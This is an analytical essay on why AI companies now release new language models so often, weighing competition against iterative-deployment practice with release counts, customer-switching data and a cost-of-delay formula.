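# Why AI companies release new models more often: competition or matured deployment practice

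## How often new AI models appear, and how the interval is counted

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then hold a conversation, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. These companies now release new versions much more often than they used to. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 nearly three years later, in March 2023. In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI each released at least one new model, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays CNBC's reporting.

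Business customers have to compare prices and abilities again after each release, and every new model needs safety tests before the public can use it. People who follow the industry disagree about what drives the pace. Some think companies are in a race and none can risk releasing late, while others think companies have learned to make, test and ship updates more efficiently and would release often even without rivals. Both groups cite counts of releases, which for 2026 range from one new model every day and a half to one every eighteen days, depending on who counts and what they include.

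### How a company makes and releases a model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing power. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. It predicts what comes next in a passage of text, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and programming languages. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions and may respond to a question with more questions.

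Pretraining is slow. According to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in July 2026. In late September, outside observers expected the model around the end of the year.

Post-training covers everything done to the base model after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the network learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. A major release can draw on every stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name, the company's September 2026 flagship, to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend).

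Throughout training, engineers save copies of the network's current state, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a model that the company can test and, if the results are good enough, release. To make a new version, a company can pretrain a new base model, which takes months, or further train a base model it already has. It can also start from another company's base model. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* records that Cognition, a company that makes coding tools, built its SWE-2.1 model by applying reinforcement learning to a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download that base model's weights (the adjustable numbers). Companies seldom say which route they took, so a version number is weak evidence of how much work went into the model.

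A point release is a numbered update within a generation, such as 5.1 after 5. Companies also sell several tiers at once, from large and expensive to small and cheap. Anthropic's tiers are Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI adopted a similar scheme with GPT-5.6. The number marks the generation, and the names Sol, Terra and Luna mark the tier, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. OpenAI later added Astra as the top tier.

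Anyone who counts releases has to decide what to do with a number of awkward cases:

- Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable carries extra safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos.
- OpenAI changed the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026 and kept the old number, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show.
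- The Chinese company DeepSeek puts a date stamp on updates within one family. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks new models, lists V4 Flash 0731 and V4 Pro 0813.
- Names can arrive late. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) refers to a "Sonnet 3.6", a name the company did not use when it launched that model.
- Some models have two plausible release dates. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) opened the GPT-5.6 series to a limited group on June 26, and general release followed about two weeks later. The interval since GPT-5.5 is 64 days on the first date and about 77 on the second.

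### What the counts find

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) provides the most useful count here because it gives figures for both the industry and single companies. It covers 67 releases of flagship text and reasoning models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI between March 14, 2023 and July 16, 2026. It excludes image and video models and counts a family of models launched on the same day as one release. The mean interval between consecutive releases from any of the seven companies was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

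新智元 looked at OpenAI and Anthropic alone and reported a fall from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026.

Broader counts produce shorter intervals. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that an AI system compiled from public release trackers, covers ten companies. It finds 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. The broadest count, in the investor Tomasz Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), uses the catalog of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It finds about 20 new models a month from major companies, or two every three days, a rate that has been flat since November 2025.

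| Count | Companies | Statistic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | seven | mean | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to mid-July) |
| Segreto | seven | median | – | – | – | 7 (to mid-July) |
| 新智元 | OpenAI and Anthropic | mean | 73 | – | – | 18 (to September) |
| Keenable | ten | mean | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | about 4 (to July) |
| Tunguz | "major labs" | mean | – | – | – | about 1.5 (to August) |

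*Pooled intervals, in days.*

Most of the disagreement comes from what each author counts as a release. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna launched together, so they count as one release under Segreto's rule. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) scores each one separately, and a tally of separate models would include all three. This difference largely explains why Tunguz finds 20 releases a month and Segreto finds between three and four. Tunguz's flat trend also contradicts Segreto less than it seems to, because the series starts in November 2025, after most of the shortening of the interval that Segreto measured.

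The choice between mean and median can matter too, because releases come in bunches. Four companies launched flagship models within eight days in July 2026, and 新智元 describes similar clusters among Chinese companies in the week before the Spring Festival and in late April. Bunching doesn't change the mean interval over a period, which depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases, but the median falls when many releases crowd together. The difference is small in Segreto's count for the first half of 2026, where the median is 7 days and the mean is 8.

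Keenable also counts only the models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index, and averages the latest five intervals between them. That average was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026. New leaders still appear far more often than they did two years ago, but by this measure the pace was fastest in late 2025.

### Why pooled figures mislead

A pooled interval can shrink even if no company releases models more often. Suppose one company releases a model every 40 days. If seven companies with the same schedule join the group, the eight together release a model every 40 ÷ 8 = 5 days on average. This is the composition effect, in which the average changes because the membership of the group changes.

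Where companies move at different speeds, their rates add up. If company 1 releases every *g*₁ days, company 2 every *g*₂ days and so on up to company *n*, the pooled interval is

1 ÷ (1/*g*₁ + 1/*g*₂ + … + 1/*g*ₙ).

Counting several companies together shortens the interval between releases, as 新智元's count shows. Ten Chinese companies released at least 28 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026. That is about one every nine days for the group, but only one every 95 days or so per company. OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 19 days over the same period. For all twelve companies combined, the interval is about six days, and the article's headline uses this figure.

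Forecasts of a new model every day rest largely on this kind of pooling. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, predicted in September that daily releases would begin in early 2027. Segreto's pooled trend reaches that rate around 2029 or 2030, but the same method gives about 2031 for Anthropic alone and 2033 for OpenAI alone. Google's 2026 trend never reaches daily releases.

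Segreto calls the industry-wide acceleration "largely a composition effect", which seems too strong given the figures in the same article. Anthropic's mean interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Under the formula above, those two companies alone account for about half of the rise in the pooled release rate between 2024 and 2026. New entrants can explain at most the other half, and probably less, since some of the remaining five companies may have sped up too. The changing mix of companies is still a good reason to distrust the eight-day figure as a description of any one company.

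### Intervals within single companies

The shorter interval within single companies is therefore what needs explaining. Anthropic has the best public record. Its *Release notes* (2026) list eleven model launches between February 5 and October 7, and Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. The twelve launches span 277 days, so the mean interval is 25 days, slightly shorter than Segreto's 29 for the first half of the year. Intervals ranged from 6 to 58 days, with a median of 21.

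Those twelve launches include every tier, and release patterns differ by tier. Anthropic's list of current and retired models, *Model deprecations*, allows a comparison of 2026 with 2025.

| Tier | Models in 2025 | Models in 2026, with launch dates |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | 0 | 3 (June 9, September 1, November 9) |
| Opus | 3 | 5 (February 5, April 16, May 28, July 24, September 22) |
| Sonnet | 3 | 3 (February 17, June 30, September 28) |
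| Haiku | 1 | 1 (October 7) |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 launched together in 2025, so that year's seven models came in six launches. In 2026 there were twelve launches. Fable, a tier that did not exist before June 2026, accounted for three of the six additional launches, and Opus for two. The sixth arose because no two tiers shared a launch day in 2026. New Sonnet and Haiku models came out no more often than before. Opus models did come out more often, with the interval falling from about 85 days between the date stamps on the 2025 models to an average of 57 days between launches in 2026. Within 2026 the Opus intervals showed no further trend: they were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. The composition effect also applies within the company, since adding a tier shortens the average interval between its launches even if no existing tier speeds up, just as adding a firm does for the industry. The mean interval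 for Opus and Fable launches counted together is 40 days.

The number of models is debatable because Anthropic also lists a Claude Mythos Preview, which the release notes don't list as a launch. Including it would bring the total to thirteen.

OpenAI's record is patchier. GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, followed by GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, according to 9to5Mac. In 2026, GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, GPT-5.6 reached the general public in the second week of July, GPT-6 Astra arrived on September 3, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on September 22. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra came next, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). The latest launch was GPT-6.2, on November 17, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

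OpenAI made seven launches in the 208 days from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, a mean interval of 35 days. Segreto found the same mean for the first half of the year, so OpenAI's interval appears to have stopped shrinking in 2026, at least for now. The mean also depends partly on how the company schedules its tiers. It released all three tiers of GPT-5.6 at once, which counts as one launch, but spread Astra, Sol and Luna over two dates in September, which counts as two. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. If only the top model of each generation counts, there have been four launches since April, with a mean interval of 69 days.

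Both companies release something roughly once a month and replace their best model every six to ten weeks. Even ten weeks is shorter than the intervals of more than 100 days that Segreto measured for 2024.

The acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI also appears under a stricter counting rule. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) set out to exclude point releases, so that a company could not look faster just by issuing more version numbers. Over the four quarters to June 2026, it counted six major releases from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta. Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled since 2023, and OpenAI's had more than doubled. However, the rule is less strict in practice than intended, since the count includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which many people would call point releases.

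The two sources that examine Google's releases disagree about whether they are becoming more frequent. Segreto finds that the interval between releases widened in 2026, while SwiftAlerts finds a steady rate through 2025 and then a burst of releases in the second quarter of 2026. With only a handful of launches a year, one or two decisions about what counts as a flagship can reverse the trend.

Segreto and SwiftAlerts are both wrong about Meta. Segreto writes in July 2026 that the company had not shipped a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, and SwiftAlerts made the same claim a month earlier. Meta had in fact released Muse Spark in April 2026. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, within the period Segreto covers, and version 1.3 on September 2. Adding the two missing releases to Segreto's count would shorten the pooled interval for 2026 by less than a day, but it matters much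 more for Meta's own record. The company went about a year without a flagship and then released at least three versions in five months, which is hard to read as a steady acceleration. Any account of why releases have sped up has to allow for companies like Google and Meta, where the interval did not shrink steadily.

### Five explanations

Release dates alone cannot settle the cause. SwiftAlerts made its chart to test a suggestion by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, that companies whose AI helps to build its successor should release faster and faster. The dates fit that idea. As SwiftAlerts concedes, they would also fit more funding, better management or a plain decision to ship more often. Five explanations cover most of what people in and around the industry have proposed:

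- Competition makes waiting expensive, because a company that releases later than its rivals may lose customers, investment or attention to them.
- Some companies follow a deliberate policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in small, frequent steps so that developers and society can learn from each one.
- Post-training has become a continuous process that yields a releasable checkpoint every few weeks, with no need to pretrain a new base model each time.
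- Each update costs less than it used to, in computing power and in staff time, partly because AI systems now do much of the engineering.
- Companies have become freer with version numbers, and now give a new name to changes that they would once have shipped without one.

These explanations can all be true at once. A company worried about competitors may well adopt a policy of releasing small improvements, use cheap post-training to make them, and give each resulting model a new version number.

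## The case that competition drives faster releases

According to the competition view, customers can easily switch models, so their spending moves to whichever good model came out most recently. A company loses revenue for every week it holds back a finished improvement, so it releases smaller improvements sooner. Its rivals then face the same choice, and the time between releases shortens across the industry.

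A simple calculation shows how strong this effect has to be. Suppose each release costs a company a fixed amount *F* in testing, staff time and marketing. Suppose also that the company loses more each day it goes without a release: *c* dollars on the first day, 2*c* on the second, and so on. Over an interval of *T* days these losses add up to about *cT*²/2. The average cost per day is then

*F*/*T* + *cT*/2,

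and it is lowest when

*T* = √(2*F*/*c*).

Inventory planners use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. Even a monopolist loses something by delaying the release of a better product, but rivals increase *c*, and this added cost of delay is called race pressure. Better tools and routines reduce *F*. Because of the square root, halving the interval between releases requires either quadrupling *c* or cutting *F* to a quarter.

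Anthropic's mean interval shortened fourfold between 2024 and the first half of 2026. If *F* had stayed the same, *c* would have had to rise sixteenfold. That is more plausible than it sounds, because *c* depends on both the revenue at stake and how fast customers leave, and a fourfold rise in each would be enough. But a company also can't release a model it hasn't finished, an important limit that the formula leaves out.

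### How easily customers switch

Much of the evidence on switching between models comes from Vercel, a cloud company. Its AI Gateway lets an application send requests to many companies' models through one connection, so a developer can change models by editing a setting. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* covers seven months of traffic through April 2026 from more than 200,000 teams. Teams that send over ten million requests a month use 35 models on average.

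In *Teams are moving to new models*, Cawley (2026) reported in November that models in Vercel's data have a half-life of about six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. Taken literally, this half-life means that a typical model loses half its traffic in six weeks and three quarters in twelve. The traffic comes from software teams that chose a tool designed for switching between models. It excludes people who chat with ChatGPT or Claude in an app and businesses that connect directly to one company's models.

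A short half-life is also limited evidence of rivalry, because customers can change models without changing companies. Anthropic launched a new Opus model every 57 days on average in 2026. If every customer stayed with one company and always used its newest model, nearly all Opus traffic would still run on models less than two months old. Vercel's own examples are moves within one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic in its first full month, although the older versions remained available. Retirements also force some customers to move. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, about four months after launching it, according to SoftwareSeni's *The Model Release Treadmill*. Frequent releases therefore partly explain the short half-life, so the half-life does not show what caused those releases.

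Retention figures have the same problem. In a July post, Tunguz (2026) reported that software companies keep roughly 90% of their customers for five months, while AI models keep from under 10% to about 40%. But a customer who moves from one version of Claude to the next is still an Anthropic customer, despite having left the older model.

Shifts in usage between companies are better evidence, and they are common among cheaper models. DeepSeek handled under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and was second only to Anthropic by July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and companies charge by the token.) Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in one month. Among coding agents, xAI and the Chinese company MiniMax had significant traffic in April but lost much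 of it in May, when DeepSeek took 49%, according to the June edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). The July edition (2026) lists GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the most used models on the gateway two weeks after its release.

More expensive models can also gain share quickly. OpenAI's share of spending on the gateway tripled between March and April, which Vercel links to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was available for only the last eight days of April, so GPT-5.4 probably accounts for much of the rise.

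Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks business spending, publishes a monthly index of what American firms pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of all the businesses that paid for AI.

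Switching models by changing a setting takes minutes, but testing whether the new model is better takes much longer. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the startup Clockwork Systems, told CNBC that if the firm wanted to evaluate ten models for a task, it might test only five because testing uses computing power. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, describes teams that try each new release, often find that it does their job no better, and stop using it. Tunguz expects customers to keep using a model once it can do a valuable job.

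Companies still have a reason to hurry when customers are loyal. If customers stay with the first model that solves their problem, the company that releases it keeps their business. The competition theory can be made to fit both loyal customers and those who switch often, so usage data alone will rarely count against it.

### Where the money goes

Data from OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many companies' models, fits this view least well. Tunguz found that 84% of the tokens there go to models that are not state of the art, even by a fairly generous test that counts a model as near the top if its benchmark score is within 10% of that week's best. Over 30 weeks from November 2025, the share going to models near the top fell slightly, from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen. If most users ignore the best models, a company loses little by releasing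 one a few weeks late. Tunguz expects each new leader to win over fewer customers than the one before.

OpenRouter's data exclude traffic that goes directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Tunguz notes. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue because prices vary widely. In one week of August, six models carried 80% of OpenRouter's volume at a blended price of $0.50 per million tokens, while Claude Fable 5 cost $20. Even if top models cost only ten times as much as the rest, a 16% share of tokens would earn them about 66% of the revenue.

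Business spending on Ramp is close to that estimate. Kharazian reports that the most capable and expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) made up 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before.

Vercel's gateway has the same split between volume and revenue. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for more than half of the gateway's tokens by August but only 14% of estimated spending.

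| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

*Open-weight models on Vercel's AI Gateway.*

Customers who spend heavily seem to switch providers less. Anthropic took 61% of spending on the gateway in both April and June, while other companies' token shares swung widely. The customers who pay the most may have little interest in switching, in which case Anthropic had little reason to hurry its releases. Or Anthropic may have kept its share because it launched Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 between those two readings. The figures fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require seeing a leading company stop releasing models while its rivals continued.

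Anthropic's launch record supports the competition view, because releases sped up in the expensive Fable and Opus tiers, where the revenue is. But customers were slow to switch to the best model, Fable 5. A month after its launch, it accounted for only 11% of what businesses on Ramp spent on Anthropic's models, according to figures Tunguz cites.

Revenue is also concentrated among customers who are well equipped to leave. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. These customers employ people who can test a new model and move work to it, and losing a few such customers would be costly.

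### The pull of investors

Companies also compete for capital. In September 2026 private investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and both companies were preparing to go public. IT之家, citing CNBC, reports that this makes the competition between the two especially intense. A launch gives investors visible evidence of progress, since they can't see how training is going inside a company.

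Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, told CNBC that model developers are competing for a share of customers' budgets. He thinks they are trying to keep up with rivals and remind software developers that they innovate at least as fast as anyone else. Zhen Lu, the chief executive of the cloud company Runpod, complained that firms now have to keep drawing attention to themselves.

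Anthropic has since listed on the Nasdaq, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It sold shares at $83 each and ended the first day worth more than $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a November opinion article arguing that releases have become a performance target.

The investor motive could help explain why companies with the same rivals behave differently. Google and Meta listed years ago and earn most of their money from advertising, so a late model does less harm to their finances. That would fit their uneven release records. But the comparison covers only four companies, and they differ in many other ways.

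### Two episodes: September 2026 and December 2025

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Abbasi told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the AI finance startup Farsight, said companies could learn of each other's plans because they rent computing power from the same few suppliers, so a change in availability can hint that a rival is preparing a launch. He also said rumors spread quickly through the industry.

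Luck could also produce such a week, depending on how one counts releases. Suppose ten equally active companies release models at random, with one release every four days between them, which is about the rate in Keenable's broad count. Four different companies would then launch within the same three days once or twice a year. With seven companies and one release every eight days, as in Segreto's stricter count of flagships, it would happen only about once a decade. The September week falls somewhere in between, because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line. It wasn't the only crowded week of the year, either. In July, Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI push new AI models* (2026) reported a similar one. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.)

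Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that everyone was speeding up, partly because the summer holidays had ended. A shared calendar would explain why releases bunched together in September even if no company was reacting to another. OpenAI also did not fully control when Astra came out. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that the model went through a formal review with the Trump administration before release.

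Executives' claims about rivals during a launch are partly marketing. OpenAI presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) called this an effort to regain the initiative. Over the following day, OpenAI changed several benchmark results in its announcement. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that some of the changes raised Astra's scores and lowered those of Anthropic's models. Willison quotes figures from Artificial Analysis' general index showing that Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Altman's remark about holidays is more believable than the launch claims because it doesn't make the product look better.

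A bigger problem with using crowded weeks as evidence is that companies can compete over launch dates without releasing more models. A company that moves a launch by three days to match a rival still releases the same number of models that year. The September week is mostly evidence about competition over dates.

Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews. At the start of December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and told them to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. The Verge reported that week that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up because of competition. OpenAI released the model on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing, and that the work had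 taken many months.

Both accounts can be true, since a rival can change the launch date of a model that is nearly finished. If The Verge was right, OpenAI launched perhaps two weeks early, but its mean interval between releases has fallen by more than two months since 2024. Launching one model early also lengthens the next interval unless the next model is early too, so competition can sustain a monthly pace only if new models keep becoming ready.

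The launches of late September 2026 are stronger evidence that competition increases the number of releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22, the same day Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, and a day later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said came close to Astra at a lower price. Last Week in AI (2026) describes these launches as a race to release smarter and cheaper models. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. Without rivals, it could have waited a week and held one launch, which would have saved its customers a round of testing. Separate teams working to separate schedules might also produce this result, but competition explains this episode more naturally than it explains the others.

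### Whether the pressure has grown

AI companies were already competing in September 2024, when *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI's rapid progress* (Lazzaro, 2024) described a rush of launches that confused customers. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models far less often that year than they do now. If competition explains the shorter intervals since then, it must have become considerably more intense.

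Competition has intensified in some respects. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. Tunguz puts the average time at the top at 41 days. These figures are partly circular as evidence of competition, because more frequent releases shorten every lead, whatever the reason for the releases.

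One measure of competition is how close the leading companies are in model rankings. In the Arena ranking, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March 2026. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 53% of the time. When the leaders are that close, a modest update can change their order, so a company gains more by releasing it promptly.

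Switching may have become easier too. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, told TechCrunch in July that many customers had built on a single AI company the year before and were now mixing several, according to CXM (2026). Rauch sells a tool for mixing them, but Ramp's figures for businesses that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with his account. A third supplier, SpaceXAI, was paid by 6.3% of businesses on Ramp in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, and Kharazian expects it to put more pressure on prices.

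It is less clear whether open-weight models have added to the pressure. Tunguz's data shows them catching up, with the best averaging 47.5% of the top score in the thirteen weeks from early November 2025 and 70.9% in the thirteen weeks to late May 2026. Stanford HAI, using Arena ratings, finds that the gap between open-weight models and the top models widened from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. The two sources use different tests and starting dates, so both may be right.

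There is good evidence that competitive pressure increased between 2023 and 2026, but much less that it increased enough to explain the faster releases on its own. Vercel's figures begin in October 2025 and Tunguz's usage series begins a month later, after much of the acceleration had already happened, so neither covers how quickly customers switched in 2023 or 2024. If the cost of a release did not fall, *c* would have had to rise sixteenfold to account for Anthropic's record, and nobody has measured a rise close to that.

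### Competition as the cause of better practice

Supporters of the competition view reply that the cost of a release fell because companies were competing. Automated tests and a steady supply of trained checkpoints take money and staff to set up, and a company will pay for them only if it gains by releasing sooner. In the formula, the average daily cost at the best interval is √(2*Fc*), so halving *F* cuts it by about 29%. That saving grows with *c*, so the more a company loses by being late, the more it gains from making releases cheaper.

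If this is right, matured deployment practice is more a later stage of the competition explanation than a rival to it. Competition also would not need to grow sixteenfold, because a fourfold rise in *c* and the fourfold fall in *F* that it encouraged would shorten the interval just as much.

The order of events is consistent with this account. GPT-4's long lead ended around the spring of 2024, and the intervals between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic roughly halved in 2025. A delay of about a year is plausible if companies first had to build the means to release more often. But the same sequence would appear if training methods had happened to improve at that time. Internal budgets or planning documents could show whether managers paid for faster releases because of rivals, but the companies don't publish them.

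There is also reason to doubt that competition was necessary. A company with no rivals would still want to spend less on each update. AI companies build coding tools to sell, and their engineers can use the same tools to prepare the next model, so releases could become cheaper as a by-product.

Even if competition led companies to release models more often, the pace may no longer depend on it. Once a company has paid for the tests and the training systems, each further release is cheap, so it might keep releasing every month even if its rivals slowed down.

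## The case that frequent releases are a deliberate policy

OpenAI argues that releasing models often, which it calls iterative deployment, lets developers find and correct faults while the stakes are low and gives society time to adjust. This reason would hold even if OpenAI had no rivals. On this view, a company that worked in private for two years and then released a far stronger model would be taking a greater risk than one that released models along the way.

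### From GPT-2 to the present

The policy began as a way to release more slowly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. In May, an update to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a plan called staged release, in which OpenAI would publish increasingly large versions so that people could study the effects of each before the next arrived. OpenAI released versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) in February, May, August and November.

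OpenAI and outside partners used those gaps of about three months for research, and the results affected OpenAI's release decisions. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives this small difference as a reason for releasing the full version. Holding it back was also protecting people less as other groups replicated GPT-2. OpenAI had spoken with more than five of these groups by August, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

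OpenAI also held back GPT-4. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that the model finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI waited six months to launch it. In the meantime, the company released ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, partly to test the computer systems that GPT-4 would need.

OpenAI made a general argument for this practice in its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The document argues for a gradual transition to AGI and a "tight feedback loop" of learning from each system, so that nobody has to get everything right at the first attempt. It also says OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because deployment was speeding up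 an unsafe race.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains how the company's thinking had changed since GPT-2. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. By 2025 it expected a long series of steadily more useful systems, each of which would help developers make the next one safe. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

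The argument is convenient for a company that sells AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that learning from real use suits OpenAI's commercial strategy, and TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* (2026) found the emphasis on learning through releases hard to reconcile with Altman's language about safety. The argument can still be right, but the best evidence that it influences OpenAI's decisions would come from cases where following it went against the company's commercial interests. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are two such cases, because OpenAI released both models later than it could have.

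The same motive is harder to attribute to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Both have published safety frameworks, which define levels of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, point out that these frameworks, like OpenAI's, cover whether to deploy a model, but not when. They therefore give no reason for monthly releases. Google even seems to prefer large steps. Parekh (2026), in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google*, reports that the company scrapped internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on earlier models. A company committed to small steps could have released one of them.

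### The premises

The argument for iterative deployment has four premises, and they do not all support a faster pace.

One argument for frequent releases is that small steps surprise people less. If capability rises at a steady rate *r*, a company that releases every *T* days makes steps of size *rT*, so halving the interval halves the step. Taken alone, this argument favors releasing as often as possible. But a small rise in general ability can carry a model past an important threshold in one field. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out about eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

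Another premise is that use reveals faults that tests miss, partly because some faults are rare. A company needs about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in ten million. If 200 testers had 100 conversations each, their chance of seeing it would be 0.2%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so the fault would probably have appeared there within a day. Tests can also mislead a company about how people will use a product. Brockman recalls that OpenAI paid about 200 people to try ChatGPT before its launch and did not expect GPT-3.5 to be popular. Demand then overwhelmed the company's systems, including the login page.

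The claim that society adapts better to gradual change is more about the pace of progress than the number of releases. If twelve small releases in a year lead to the same capability as two large ones, people get more chances to adjust but no more time. Altman writes that society and technology have to develop together and that this takes time. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that slowing down might be necessary for society to adapt. If frequent releases also speed up progress, for example by helping companies raise money for the next model, they give society less time to adapt.

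Some evidence from cybersecurity supports OpenAI's last premise, that lessons from each release improve the next. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards with every launch since February 2026. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

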